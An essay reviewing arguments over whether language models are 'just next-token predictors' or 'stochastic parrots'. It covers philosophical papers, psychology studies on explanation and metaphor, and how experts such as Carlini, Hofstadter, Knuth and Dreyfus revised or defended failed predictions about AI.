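Millière and Buckner think that knowing how a network is designed and trained is often not enough to tell what it can do. They describe an old dispute over whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts in new ways, as a person who understands "jump" and "twice" understands "jump twice". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks either can't account for this ability or account for it only by imitating a conventional symbol-processing system. A 2018 test called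 SCAN made it possible to check the first possibility by requiring a network to turn commands into actions ("jump twice" into JUMP JUMP), including combinations that were not in its training data. Early networks did rather badly, but many later ones scored well or perfectly, some with a modified design and others just with better training. No score can rule out the second possibility, because Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that a successful network must be imitating a symbolic system.

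In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, written with Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, Grzankowski compares the slogan to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which holds that natural selection really acts only on genes. George Williams and Richard Dawkins popularised this view. One difficulty is that some stretches of DNA spread by copying themselves around the genome, even when this harms the organism. To explain how common they become, a biologist has to consider both how well the DNA copies itself and how well the organism carrying it survives.

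Next-token prediction likewise explains how a model assembles a paragraph but not why it produces that paragraph rather than another. Grzankowski imagines one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. The two models had different training text, as a defender of the slogan can point out, but that explanation depends on what each network learned, which the word "just" leaves out.

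Grzankowski also asks why people who want to be hard-nosed stop at tokens. A language model is equally "just" a great deal of arithmetic, but hardly anyone considers that a complete account of what it does. On this view, people stop at tokens because developers optimised the network to predict them. But developers then optimised it again in post-training to answer questions, so by the same standard it is also a question answerer. Similarly, Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its maker has hardly altered the formula to suit them.

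This is a good argument about what to call a chatbot, but less helpful for predicting what one can do. GPT-3 was a base model, so by this standard it was a text predictor that people used for other things, as they do with WD-40. It could still add three-digit numbers most of the time, though nobody had optimised it for arithmetic.

### Arguing from failures

*Deflating Deflationism* examines two more careful ways of arguing that a model lacks some mental capacity. People also use both to argue about abilities. In the paper, Grzankowski and colleagues define inflationism as the view that at least some descriptions of LLMs as having beliefs, understanding and so on are accurate, and deflationism as the denial of that view.

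The first, which they call the robustness strategy, starts from fragile performance. Suppose a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has cheated or memorised the questions. Similarly, if a model can solve a problem but fails when someone changes the names in it, it may never have had the general ability.

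Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but think people apply it too quickly. One objection uses Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar, and a model might likewise fail for reasons other than lacking the ability.

Another objection is that people make similar mistakes. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving it for altered versions in which the mother had died. One commentator took this as proof of "pure regurgitation",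 but nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

It is also hard to say how closely a model must resemble a person to have beliefs. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs. But the discomfort may only tend to accompany belief in humans, in which case a system could have beliefs without it.

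The robustness strategy is easiest to defend when it is used on a large scale. The objections to it are strong against a single riddle but much weaker against Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved far fewer of the disguised problems than of the ordinary ones, even with a key to the words. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence. However, the result may not extend to untested models, since o1-preview got a very different result on the same problems.

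### Arguing from how a model was made

The etiological strategy is to argue from a model's origins. In one version, the training already explains a model's answer, so there is no need to mention reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that two explanations can both be correct. Nerve signals can explain why someone reached for a glass, and so can thirst. Someone who thinks that token prediction rules out reasoning has to explain why nerve signals don't rule out thirst.

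Another version of the argument is that a model's training history rules out a mental explanation of its behavior. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model trained without a listener could not represent what its reader is thinking. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write. Post-training on human ratings also encourages this, since guessing what raters want leads to higher scores. A critic would have to look inside a model to show that it has learned nothing of the kind.

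The analogies hold in one important case, when a chatbot reports a feeling. Training text is full of people describing pain, joy and confusion, so a model would learn to write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Because training is a good alternative explanation for the report, the report is poor evidence of experience. Similarly, a correct answer is poor evidence of ability when the question and its answer were both in the training data.

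A stronger defence than this concession is that "it predicts the next token" can yield a forecast, though Grzankowski and colleagues complain that it is too uninformative to do so. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a text predictor should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. When they tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13% when they were unlikely ones. The cipher works the same way in both cases, so a person following the rule would have had much less reason to do worse on the unlikely messages.

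Knowing how a model was made can therefore help predict where it will make mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model will always fail there. GPT-4 decoded some of the unlikely messages, and better training could raise the share decoded.

Grzankowski and colleagues end by defending what they call modest inflationism. They think we can legitimately say that a chatbot believes or knows something, if "believes" means roughly that it has an internal state with the right content and the right effects on its behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They admit that this thin account of belief may be wrong for people, who have richer beliefs, but argue that it still picks out something genuinely mental. A deflationist can reasonably reply that they reach this conclusion by choosing a definition that is easy to meet.

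### Six misconceptions

Lin applies a similar diagnosis to six popular beliefs about language models. Each starts from something true:

| Belief | What is true | What people wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete or a parrot | Base models learn by predicting tokens | A finished product can do no more than that suggests |
| It is the average of the internet | Training fits the model to a vast amount of text | Its writing has to be bland |
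| It only memorises | Models reproduce some passages | Everything they write is copied |
| It remembers everything about its users, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the weights, but a product may store conversations | The model learns from each chat, or no data is kept |
| Post-training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | There is a neutral model underneath |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Success proves there is a mind, or is trivial without one |

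Lin calls these beliefs folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people use to decide how to treat a technology. Researchers have them too, often alongside an accurate technical account, which may be why people who know how training works can still be persuaded by the slogans. For example, a researcher can explain token prediction correctly in a lecture and later dismiss a surprising result as autocomplete.

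The slogans also appear in official policies. As of April 2026, the policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both stated that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin recommends that such policies name particular tasks and specify how reliably a given system does them. A journal editor could then check the claims, which isn't possible with a statement about all creative thinking.

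Lin's article is an essay and doesn't measure how many people hold these beliefs or how many mistakes those beliefs cause. Lin also takes a side, holding that current models lack human-like understanding and stable beliefs. An inflationist could object that this judgement needs as much evidence as the slogans do.

### Explanations from a lower level

Psychologists have tested whether people simply like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. If people do, "it is only predicting tokens" might feel like a better explanation than it is.

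In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor had 147 online workers and 112 psychology students rate explanations of scientific findings from −3 to 3. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that they are defending territory, and the bad one only restated the finding. Half the participants read explanations with an added detail from a more basic science, which for the lizards was a sentence about testosterone. Experts had confirmed that the added details explained nothing further.

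Explanations with the added detail scored 1.26 on average, slightly higher than the 1.04 for those without it. The explanation's quality had over five times as large an effect, with good explanations scoring 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. The effect of the added detail was clearest for psychology findings with added neuroscience and only marginal in four other sciences. In social science, adding psychology lowered the ratings. The online workers were the most easily swayed by bad explanations, and the added detail raised their ratings of these from 0.52 to 0.99. The same three researchers published the finding in *Cognition* in 2016 as evidence of a general preference for reductive explanations.

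Later studies make this doubtful. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect did not appear in any of three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. The entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* in FORRT's replication database records another failure, from a student project. That failure is weaker evidence, because the students also did not find a significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, which had been the strongest result in the original.

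The narrower effect, for irrelevant neuroscience, has more support. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, including 84 with a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. If AI researchers are like these neuroscientists, they should be fairly resistant to irrelevant technical detail about their own subject, and their liking for "just next-token prediction" must have some other cause.

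Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which methods scientists should use to study various findings. People mostly chose methods from the same field or the next one down, such as chemistry for a question about biology, rather than going straight to physics. Critics of language models also tend to go down one level, to tokens, rather than to the arithmetic or the electrons in the chip. This is only a resemblance, since the study had nothing to do with AI.

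### Protecting what is distinctively human

A person who feels threatened by a machine that writes well might find it comforting to hear that the machine is only a parrot. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Santoro and Monin, whose 2023 article reports five studies with 5,111 people. They first sorted 20 human traits into "shared" ones, such as using logic or language, for which people thought AI had some capacity, and "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality, for which people thought it had none. In the main test, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article about an AI revolution or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential to being human.

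The researchers named this the AI Effect. Computer scientists already used that name for a related complaint, that people stop regarding a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. But Santoro and Monin's participants changed their view of people, while someone who calls ChatGPT autocomplete is making a claim about the machine. The participants also accepted that AI could use language to some degree, which the parrot analogy, as many people understand it, denies. The study supports the idea that AI news leads people to look for what sets humans apart, but it doesn't show that this makes them believe deflationary analogies.

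### Crime as a beast, AI as a thief

It is also uncertain how much a metaphor can change anyone's mind. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. The text described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it. A little over 70% of the first group proposed more policing and punishment, compared with about 55% of the second. Very few readers in either group thought the metaphor had influenced them.

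Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in four experiments in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the text. Reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement, and the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that did find an effect. A single word can perhaps shift some people's judgement a little under some conditions, but that is too small and limited an effect to support a theory of public opinion.

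In *From tools to thieves*, the largest study of metaphors for AI, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief, the group closest to Chomsky's "high-tech plagiarism". Neither parrots nor autocomplete had its own group, so these analogies seem to be much more common among people who write about AI than among the public.

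Over the period, comparisons that made AI seem human became 34% more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. People's metaphors also helped predict how much they trusted AI. Age, sex, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding choice of metaphor raised this to about 15%, and adding how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor sounded raised it to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues caution that their data can't show cause and effect, and distrust may well have come first.

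These studies tested students, online workers and other members of the public. The only specialists were the neuroscientists in Väth and colleagues' study, and none of the studies was designed to test AI experts. Using this research to explain why a professor of computer science calls a model a parrot is therefore guesswork.

### Motives for repeating an analogy

People often repeat an analogy for social reasons, such as resisting marketing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD, and "autocomplete" is a quick and satisfying reply. Each exaggerated claim by a company, such as the one about the ten Erdős problems, makes the deflationary reply look wiser.

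Another reason to use these analogies is to keep attention on harms that are already happening. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems and raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation. Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors on the parrot paper replied that such talk distracts from exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. If a model is only a parrot, it is hard to imagine it taking over the world, so the analogy suits people who want governments to deal with present harms first. But it can also work against them, because, as Lin points out, treating models as mere parrots leads people to underestimate the risks of misuse and unreliability at scale, which are present harms too.

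The parrot paper owed some of its fame to a dispute at Google. In November 2020 managers there told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru left in early December. She says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned. Newspapers covered the dispute widely, months before the paper appeared at a conference. By January 2024 the phrase "stochastic parrot" was so familiar that the American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year.

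Some critics also had professional reasons to doubt language models. In Chomsky's theory, children need built-in grammar, and the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute it. Researchers in Kambhampati's field build planning programs that a good enough language model might replace, and LeCun now runs a company that is developing an alternative. But people also choose their field or start a company because of what they already believe, and LeCun criticised language models for years before he had a company.

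Journalists need phrases that are short and easy to picture. "A blurry JPEG of the web" fits into a headline, while Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and intents doesn't. When journalists shorten an argument, they drop the qualifications first, so a claim about systems trained only on text becomes a claim about chatbots, and then about AI.

These motives help explain why the analogies spread, but they don't make the analogies false. GPT-3 did write "You are now dead" after the grape juice, whatever Marcus and Davis hoped to find. *Deflating Deflationism* has four authors, two of whom work at Google, which sells language models, but that doesn't answer its objections. Dismissing a view because of where it came from applies the etiological strategy to people. A motive is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, as one would with a drug company's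 own trial.

### Minds, brains and aliens

Flattering comparisons persuade people in much the same way. In *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the field's ordinary vocabulary is full of metaphors. Researchers speak of agents that learn, reason and have goals, and people easily forget that these words first described humans and animals. The choice of comparison can matter in court. AI companies have compared training to a person reading books, which is legal, while publishers have compared it to copying the books.

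The term "neural network" suggests a comparison with the brain, which is partly accurate because brain cells inspired the design. A reader may then assume that the network also develops, remembers and feels as a brain does. This reverses the redescription fallacy by inferring that a system has an ability because it can be described in impressive terms. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, people who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did.

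Sejnowski compared language models to a space alien that had suddenly appeared and could talk to us. The comparison is useful as a warning not to expect human strengths and weaknesses, but less useful for making predictions, since almost any behaviour is compatible with being an alien. A ridiculous mistake can be interpreted as a sign of a different kind of intelligence, just as someone who calls the model a parrot can attribute a correct answer to luck.

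Comparisons with children and students do lead to predictions, and some of these fail too. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects later models to keep advancing in the same way. GPT-4 did pass many exams that such a student would take. But it failed to multiply two four-digit numbers in Newman's test, which a smart high-school student can do with pencil and paper.

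## How expert communities responded when predictions failed

When language models did things that critics had ruled out, a few critics said publicly they had been wrong. Others narrowed the claim, said it had never been a prediction, set a harder test, shifted their criticism to the harm models do, or looked for a better analogy. Any of these can be a reasonable response to new evidence or a way to protect a mistaken belief.

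### Admitting a mistake

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, gave one of the fullest retractions. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) writes that he reviewed talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021 and found he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He had thought of language models as toys, even after GPT-3 and then PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could explain jokes. He had been fairly certain that next-token prediction would never produce a model of the world inside the network, or answers that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

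Carlini still suspects that something fundamental will limit language models, but has "no earthly idea" what. Physics explains why a tower can't reach the moon, but he knows of no similar law for language models. He therefore asks anyone who believes in a limit to commit now to a specific task that would change their mind if a model did it. One limit he suggests is that a model can't do better than the best example in its training data, though he notes that models trained on weak players' chess games have already learned to play better than those players. He thought the production of new knowledge might be the last barrier, and the hardest to define. The proofs of 2026 count as new knowledge by most definitions.

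Carlini disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay. That might be a reason to discount his view of the future, but his admission about the past is easier to trust because it is embarrassing and can be checked against the talks.

A year after his questions about the Golden Gate Bridge, Douglas Hofstadter told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter* that he had changed his mind. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near human minds. He said his core beliefs were now collapsing, and that he thought about this every day and felt depressed.

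He also rejected the view that everything a chatbot produces is inherently meaningless. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that built sentences by taking random paths through a grammar, and its words meant nothing because nothing connected them to the world. He came to think that symbols gain meaning when they track the world consistently over a long time, and that the words of newer systems increasingly do. Bender and Koller's account of meaning instead requires a speaker's intent. He still noticed mistakes, and mentioned a chatbot's "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails at 4.

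Hofstadter was most surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Several readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, a forum post about his interview, replied that a model does have a loop, because it reads the tokens it has already written before producing the next one. His old premise that the network has no loop was therefore roughly right for a single token but not for a whole answer.

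Hofstadter's change of mind was only partial. Days later he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about a passage that GPT-4 had written in his voice. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him calling the passage "a travesty from top to bottom". He thought it a deep mistake to treat a system with no experience outside text as an authority on the world. It is consistent to believe that models are untrustworthy now and that they will soon overtake people. According to the forum post, Hofstadter had been voicing such fears in private since at least 2014. If so, people who quoted his 2022 article as the verdict of a confident sceptic were missing the fears he already had.

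Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, is a milder case. In April 2023 he had a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT. Knuth (2023) thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write, but found that the answers included a confident but invented account of a novel's chapter structure and failed to account for stock markets being closed on Saturdays. He decided to leave research on such systems to others and work on things that were "authentic and trustworthy".

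Three years later, a model solved a problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points that wraps around at the edges, with arrows leading from each point one step forward in each of the three directions. All 3*m*³ arrows must be divided into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved it for *m* = 3 and wanted a general method. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a method for odd *m* on its 31st attempt, about an hour after it started. Stappers checked the method for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works.

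Knuth (2026) reports in *Claude's Cycles* that Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to write down its progress, and that Claude got stuck on even values of *m*. OpenAI's models later produced a method for even values from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of it that nobody had to edit. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He had made no prediction in 2023 that could fail, so this was a cheerful change of attitude rather than the retraction of a forecast.

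A retraction is most useful when it identifies the premise that failed, as Carlini's does, but it is not evidence for the view that replaces the old one. Hofstadter once expected that machines would take hundreds of years to eclipse people and later thought they might do so in five years, or twenty, but being badly wrong the first time doesn't make his later estimate more reliable.

### Narrower claims and harder tests

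Kambhampati and Chollet both responded to the success of reasoning models by treating them as a different kind of system. This is fair if the critic named that kind of system in advance, as Chollet largely had, or if the narrower claim, about models without reasoning training, makes predictions of its own. Kambhampati made the distinction only after seeing o1's results, but his narrower claim still implied that models without this training would keep failing at disguised planning problems, and GPT-4.1 did.

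Arguing that a system doesn't count as an LLM protects a prediction from counterevidence if the critic does it only when the system succeeds. Marcus's "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?" was about the failures of reasoning models on Apple's puzzles. Anyone who counts those failures as evidence about LLMs has to count the Olympiad medals and the planning results too.

Bender's reply that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, applies to the phrase but not to the testable claims published with it. Whether a text made a prediction depends on whether it ruled anything out. If it ruled out nothing, then no prediction failed, but readers also had no reason to infer a limit from it.

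A harder test is legitimate if its designer first acknowledges that the old one was passed, and if the designer chose the standard before seeing the result. Chollet did both when o3 passed ARC-AGI-1. A critic who keeps proposing new tests without ever saying what the old ones showed is making a claim that no result can refute, which is why Carlini advises committing in advance.

### From ability to harm

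*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the remark that sceptics have increasingly moved to "prescriptive" versions of their claims, about what people should do with models instead of what models can do. This is one reader's impression, and nobody seems to have measured how common the shift is.

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because readers make sense of it, and that good output may only show how closely a system models its training data. She closed with a call for refusal, saying that in education, healthcare and the law, synthetic text looks like a quick fix but is worse than nothing. This was consistent with the parrot paper, most of which was about harm. But "worse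 than nothing" is partly a claim about performance, which researchers could test by comparing patients or pupils who get a chatbot's help with those who get none. The results might differ between the three fields.

*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, separates the two questions more cleanly. It accepts that language models are useful to millions of people and argues that their usefulness is the problem. A voter can want to abolish guns even though a gun is useful to a Texan with rattlesnakes in the house. Students find chatbots useful because they remove mental effort, but that effort is how people learn. This argument doesn't depend on the models being bad at anything, so benchmark scores couldn't refute it, though evidence about learning could.

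The same essay also claims that no objective measure can universally judge a deployed model's output, so in practice all that matters is whether the user finds it useful. If this means only that no single measure covers every kind of answer, it is true but unimportant. A program can still check a sum or a proof, whatever the user thinks of it. The argument about schools doesn't depend on this claim and would be stronger without it.

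Critics can legitimately shift from what the models can do to the harm they cause, provided they leave the question of ability open to evidence. If they still assume the models can't do much, but answer contrary evidence by saying that ability was never the point, they are shielding that assumption from being tested.

### Stochastic flocks

In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio tries to update the analogy. He opens with "AI technology is advancing," and accepts that agents can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, and that having agents check one another's output has fixed some of the old unreliability. He still thinks each model is a parrot, so a system of agents is a flock, and its mistakes can pile up unnoticed. One of his examples is a household finance program that works for the single man who made it but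 leads to overdraft fees for a single mother.

Unlike the old analogy, the new one draws attention to errors that can arise between agents as well as inside one. Salvaggio's essay was written to get away from arguments about what models can't do, but it makes another one, that hallucinations are mathematically impossible to eliminate. It links to a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which argues nearly the reverse. According to the paper, a base model that matches its training text well will make some errors, but a model can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know", and current tests discourage this by giving no credit for it.

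Salvaggio meant the piece as a defence of the parrot paper, but Bender did not take it that way. His account of the exchange, which includes her posts, is in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*. He had written on the social network Bluesky that he was "kind of done" with the parrot framing because it made everyone "too weird about it". Bender replied that the hostility to the metaphor was not unrelated to misogyny, a point Salvaggio accepted, and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. A week later she wrote that she had at first read no further than his opening sentence. She asked which systems he meant by "AI", how he was measuring "advancing", and whom he was arguing with.

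Her question about measurement was good. Salvaggio answers that the advance he had in mind was in marketing and user experience, but the article had also told readers to expect "true advances" in the models. He adds that expert critiques never depended on the models being useless. This is true of the parrot paper's arguments about carbon emissions and undocumented data, and of much research on bias and labour, but not of the octopus thought experiment, in which the octopus fails because it can't give useful advice about a bear.

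Salvaggio says that before this dispute, an essay by Margaret Mitchell, one of the parrot paper's four authors, had made him wonder whether flocks were the right way to extend the metaphor. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explains that the phrase was meant to name an error in logic: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that models are intelligent because they produce it. That is a real error, and ELIZA's users made it. By March 2026, though, people who thought the models were capable mostly cited results like Knuth's cycles, which nobody had judged by their fluency.

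### Seven defences from political forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond to failed forecasts in politics and economics, where the stakes were higher. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he lists seven ways in which they defended their failed forecasts. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each defense applied to language models.

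| Defence | How it might sound about language models |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast weren't met | "That was a reasoning model. I meant language models." |
| Something unexpected intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen reasoning training." |
| It nearly happened as I said | "It passed, but only with a huge amount of computing." |
| I was only wrong about the timing | "It will happen, just two years later than I said." |
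| The subject is too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast this technology." |
| I made the right mistake | "Better to underrate the models than believe the companies." |
| Something unlikely happened | "I said it was improbable, not impossible." |

Some of these defences are true. An expert who expected Quebec to vote for independence in 1995 was nearly right, since the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Tetlock's evidence of bias was that experts used the defences selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed found them much more convincing than those whose forecasts had come true, who seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. Experts who explained most things with one big idea relied on the defences more than those who drew on many smaller ones. In the debate about language models, "it's only autocomplete" and "scale is all you need" are both big ideas of this kind.

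The defence about timing is available mainly to optimists, because someone who said a thing would never happen can't claim to have been wrong only about when. Tetlock's list doesn't include "It was never a prediction" because he had made his experts write down probabilities beforehand.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Well-known critics and enthusiasts may not represent their field. In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports on 480 people, 327 of whom had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. The survey asked respondents to guess how everyone else would answer, as well as for their own views.

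In 2022, the field was split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could. For models that also learn from images or other data, 67% agreed. Neither side could therefore claim a consensus.

The biggest surprise was that only 17% of respondents thought larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, though respondents guessed that 47% would think so. People who doubted that scale was enough were a much larger majority than they believed. This might help explain why some critics wrote as though they were challenging an orthodoxy, but the survey can't establish that. The respondents were also volunteers who made up a small share of the field. Whether scale is enough remains unsettled, because reasoning training was arguably a new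 technique rather than a larger version of an old one.

Sireesh Gururaja, Amanda Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Many saw the arrival of large models as the latest of several waves. In each wave, a new method appears, most people rush to collect the easy gains, and the field looks for new ideas when those gains run out. Someone who had lived through two such waves had good reason to expect the gains from this one to run out too. The researchers also described changes with fewer precedents, such as the field's dependence on the same few models and software tools.

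John Pavlus interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for *Quanta*'s oral history *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (2025). Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania recalled a career crisis after getting early access to GPT-3, because work that had once taken a doctoral student years now seemed possible in weeks. Others remembered the argument over the octopus paper as a dispute about the field's purpose. The claim that a model has solved translation without any linguistics challenges the value of a linguist's expertise as well as their predictions. But the researchers were recalling these events several years later, and people tend to overestimate how well they foresaw what happened.

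An earlier generation of AI researchers responded to failed forecasts by making fewer of them. Muehlhauser (2016), a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, notes that a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The optimism of the 1960s was less widespread than its famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. One of the most famous quotations may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Carlini's essay on humility repeats the quotation as fact, although Minsky denied saying it and other researchers said the article contained imaginary quotes.

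### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that chess programs still couldn't play even at an amateur level and that a ten-year-old had beaten one of them. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus, to the delight of AI researchers. Dreyfus answered that he had described only the programs of 1965, much as Bender later answered her critics.

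Dreyfus had a better case than his opponents allowed, but he had also given a reason to expect chess programs to stay weak. He argued that good players see at once which part of the board matters, while a program has to count out the possibilities, which multiply too fast. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) means examining roughly 35¹⁰, or 3 million billion, positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and would have needed about 160 days. But a program can skip any line of play that it already knows to be worse than another. In the best case, this pruning cuts the number to about twice its square root, or 100 million positions, which Deep Blue could examine in half a second. Dreyfus was right that the possibilities multiply quickly, but he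 didn't foresee how far pruning and faster chips would get around the problem. Simon correctly predicted that a program would become champion, but it happened 30 years later than he expected.

Dreyfus's broader critique did much better. He argued that human skill rests on a feel for situations that nobody can write out as rules, so programs built from explicit rules would stay brittle outside tidy problems. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus was partly to blame, because he kept writing that a "digital computer" couldn't do something when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Today's language models contradict his literal claim because they run on digital computers, but they are consistent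 with much of what he meant because they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules about the world.

### A theorem about simple networks

The mathematician Seymour Papert, one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics, then wrote a famous critique of his own. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Minsky analysed the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, the perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

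No amount of training can make such a unit output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise, because no suitable weights exist. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ is at least 0. With only the first on, the output must be 1, so the weight *w*₁ is greater than θ, and by the same reasoning so is *w*₂. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are on, although it should output 0.

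A network with an extra layer can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this. Their theorems went well beyond this example, but they covered networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, they offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with more layers could learn tasks of this kind.

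Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account that funding for them "soon dwindled to almost nothing", though other histories of AI in the 1970s differ on who lost money and when. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the book came to be seen as a decisive refutation partly because rivals were competing for money and attention. He also argued that some researchers kept working on neural networks throughout.

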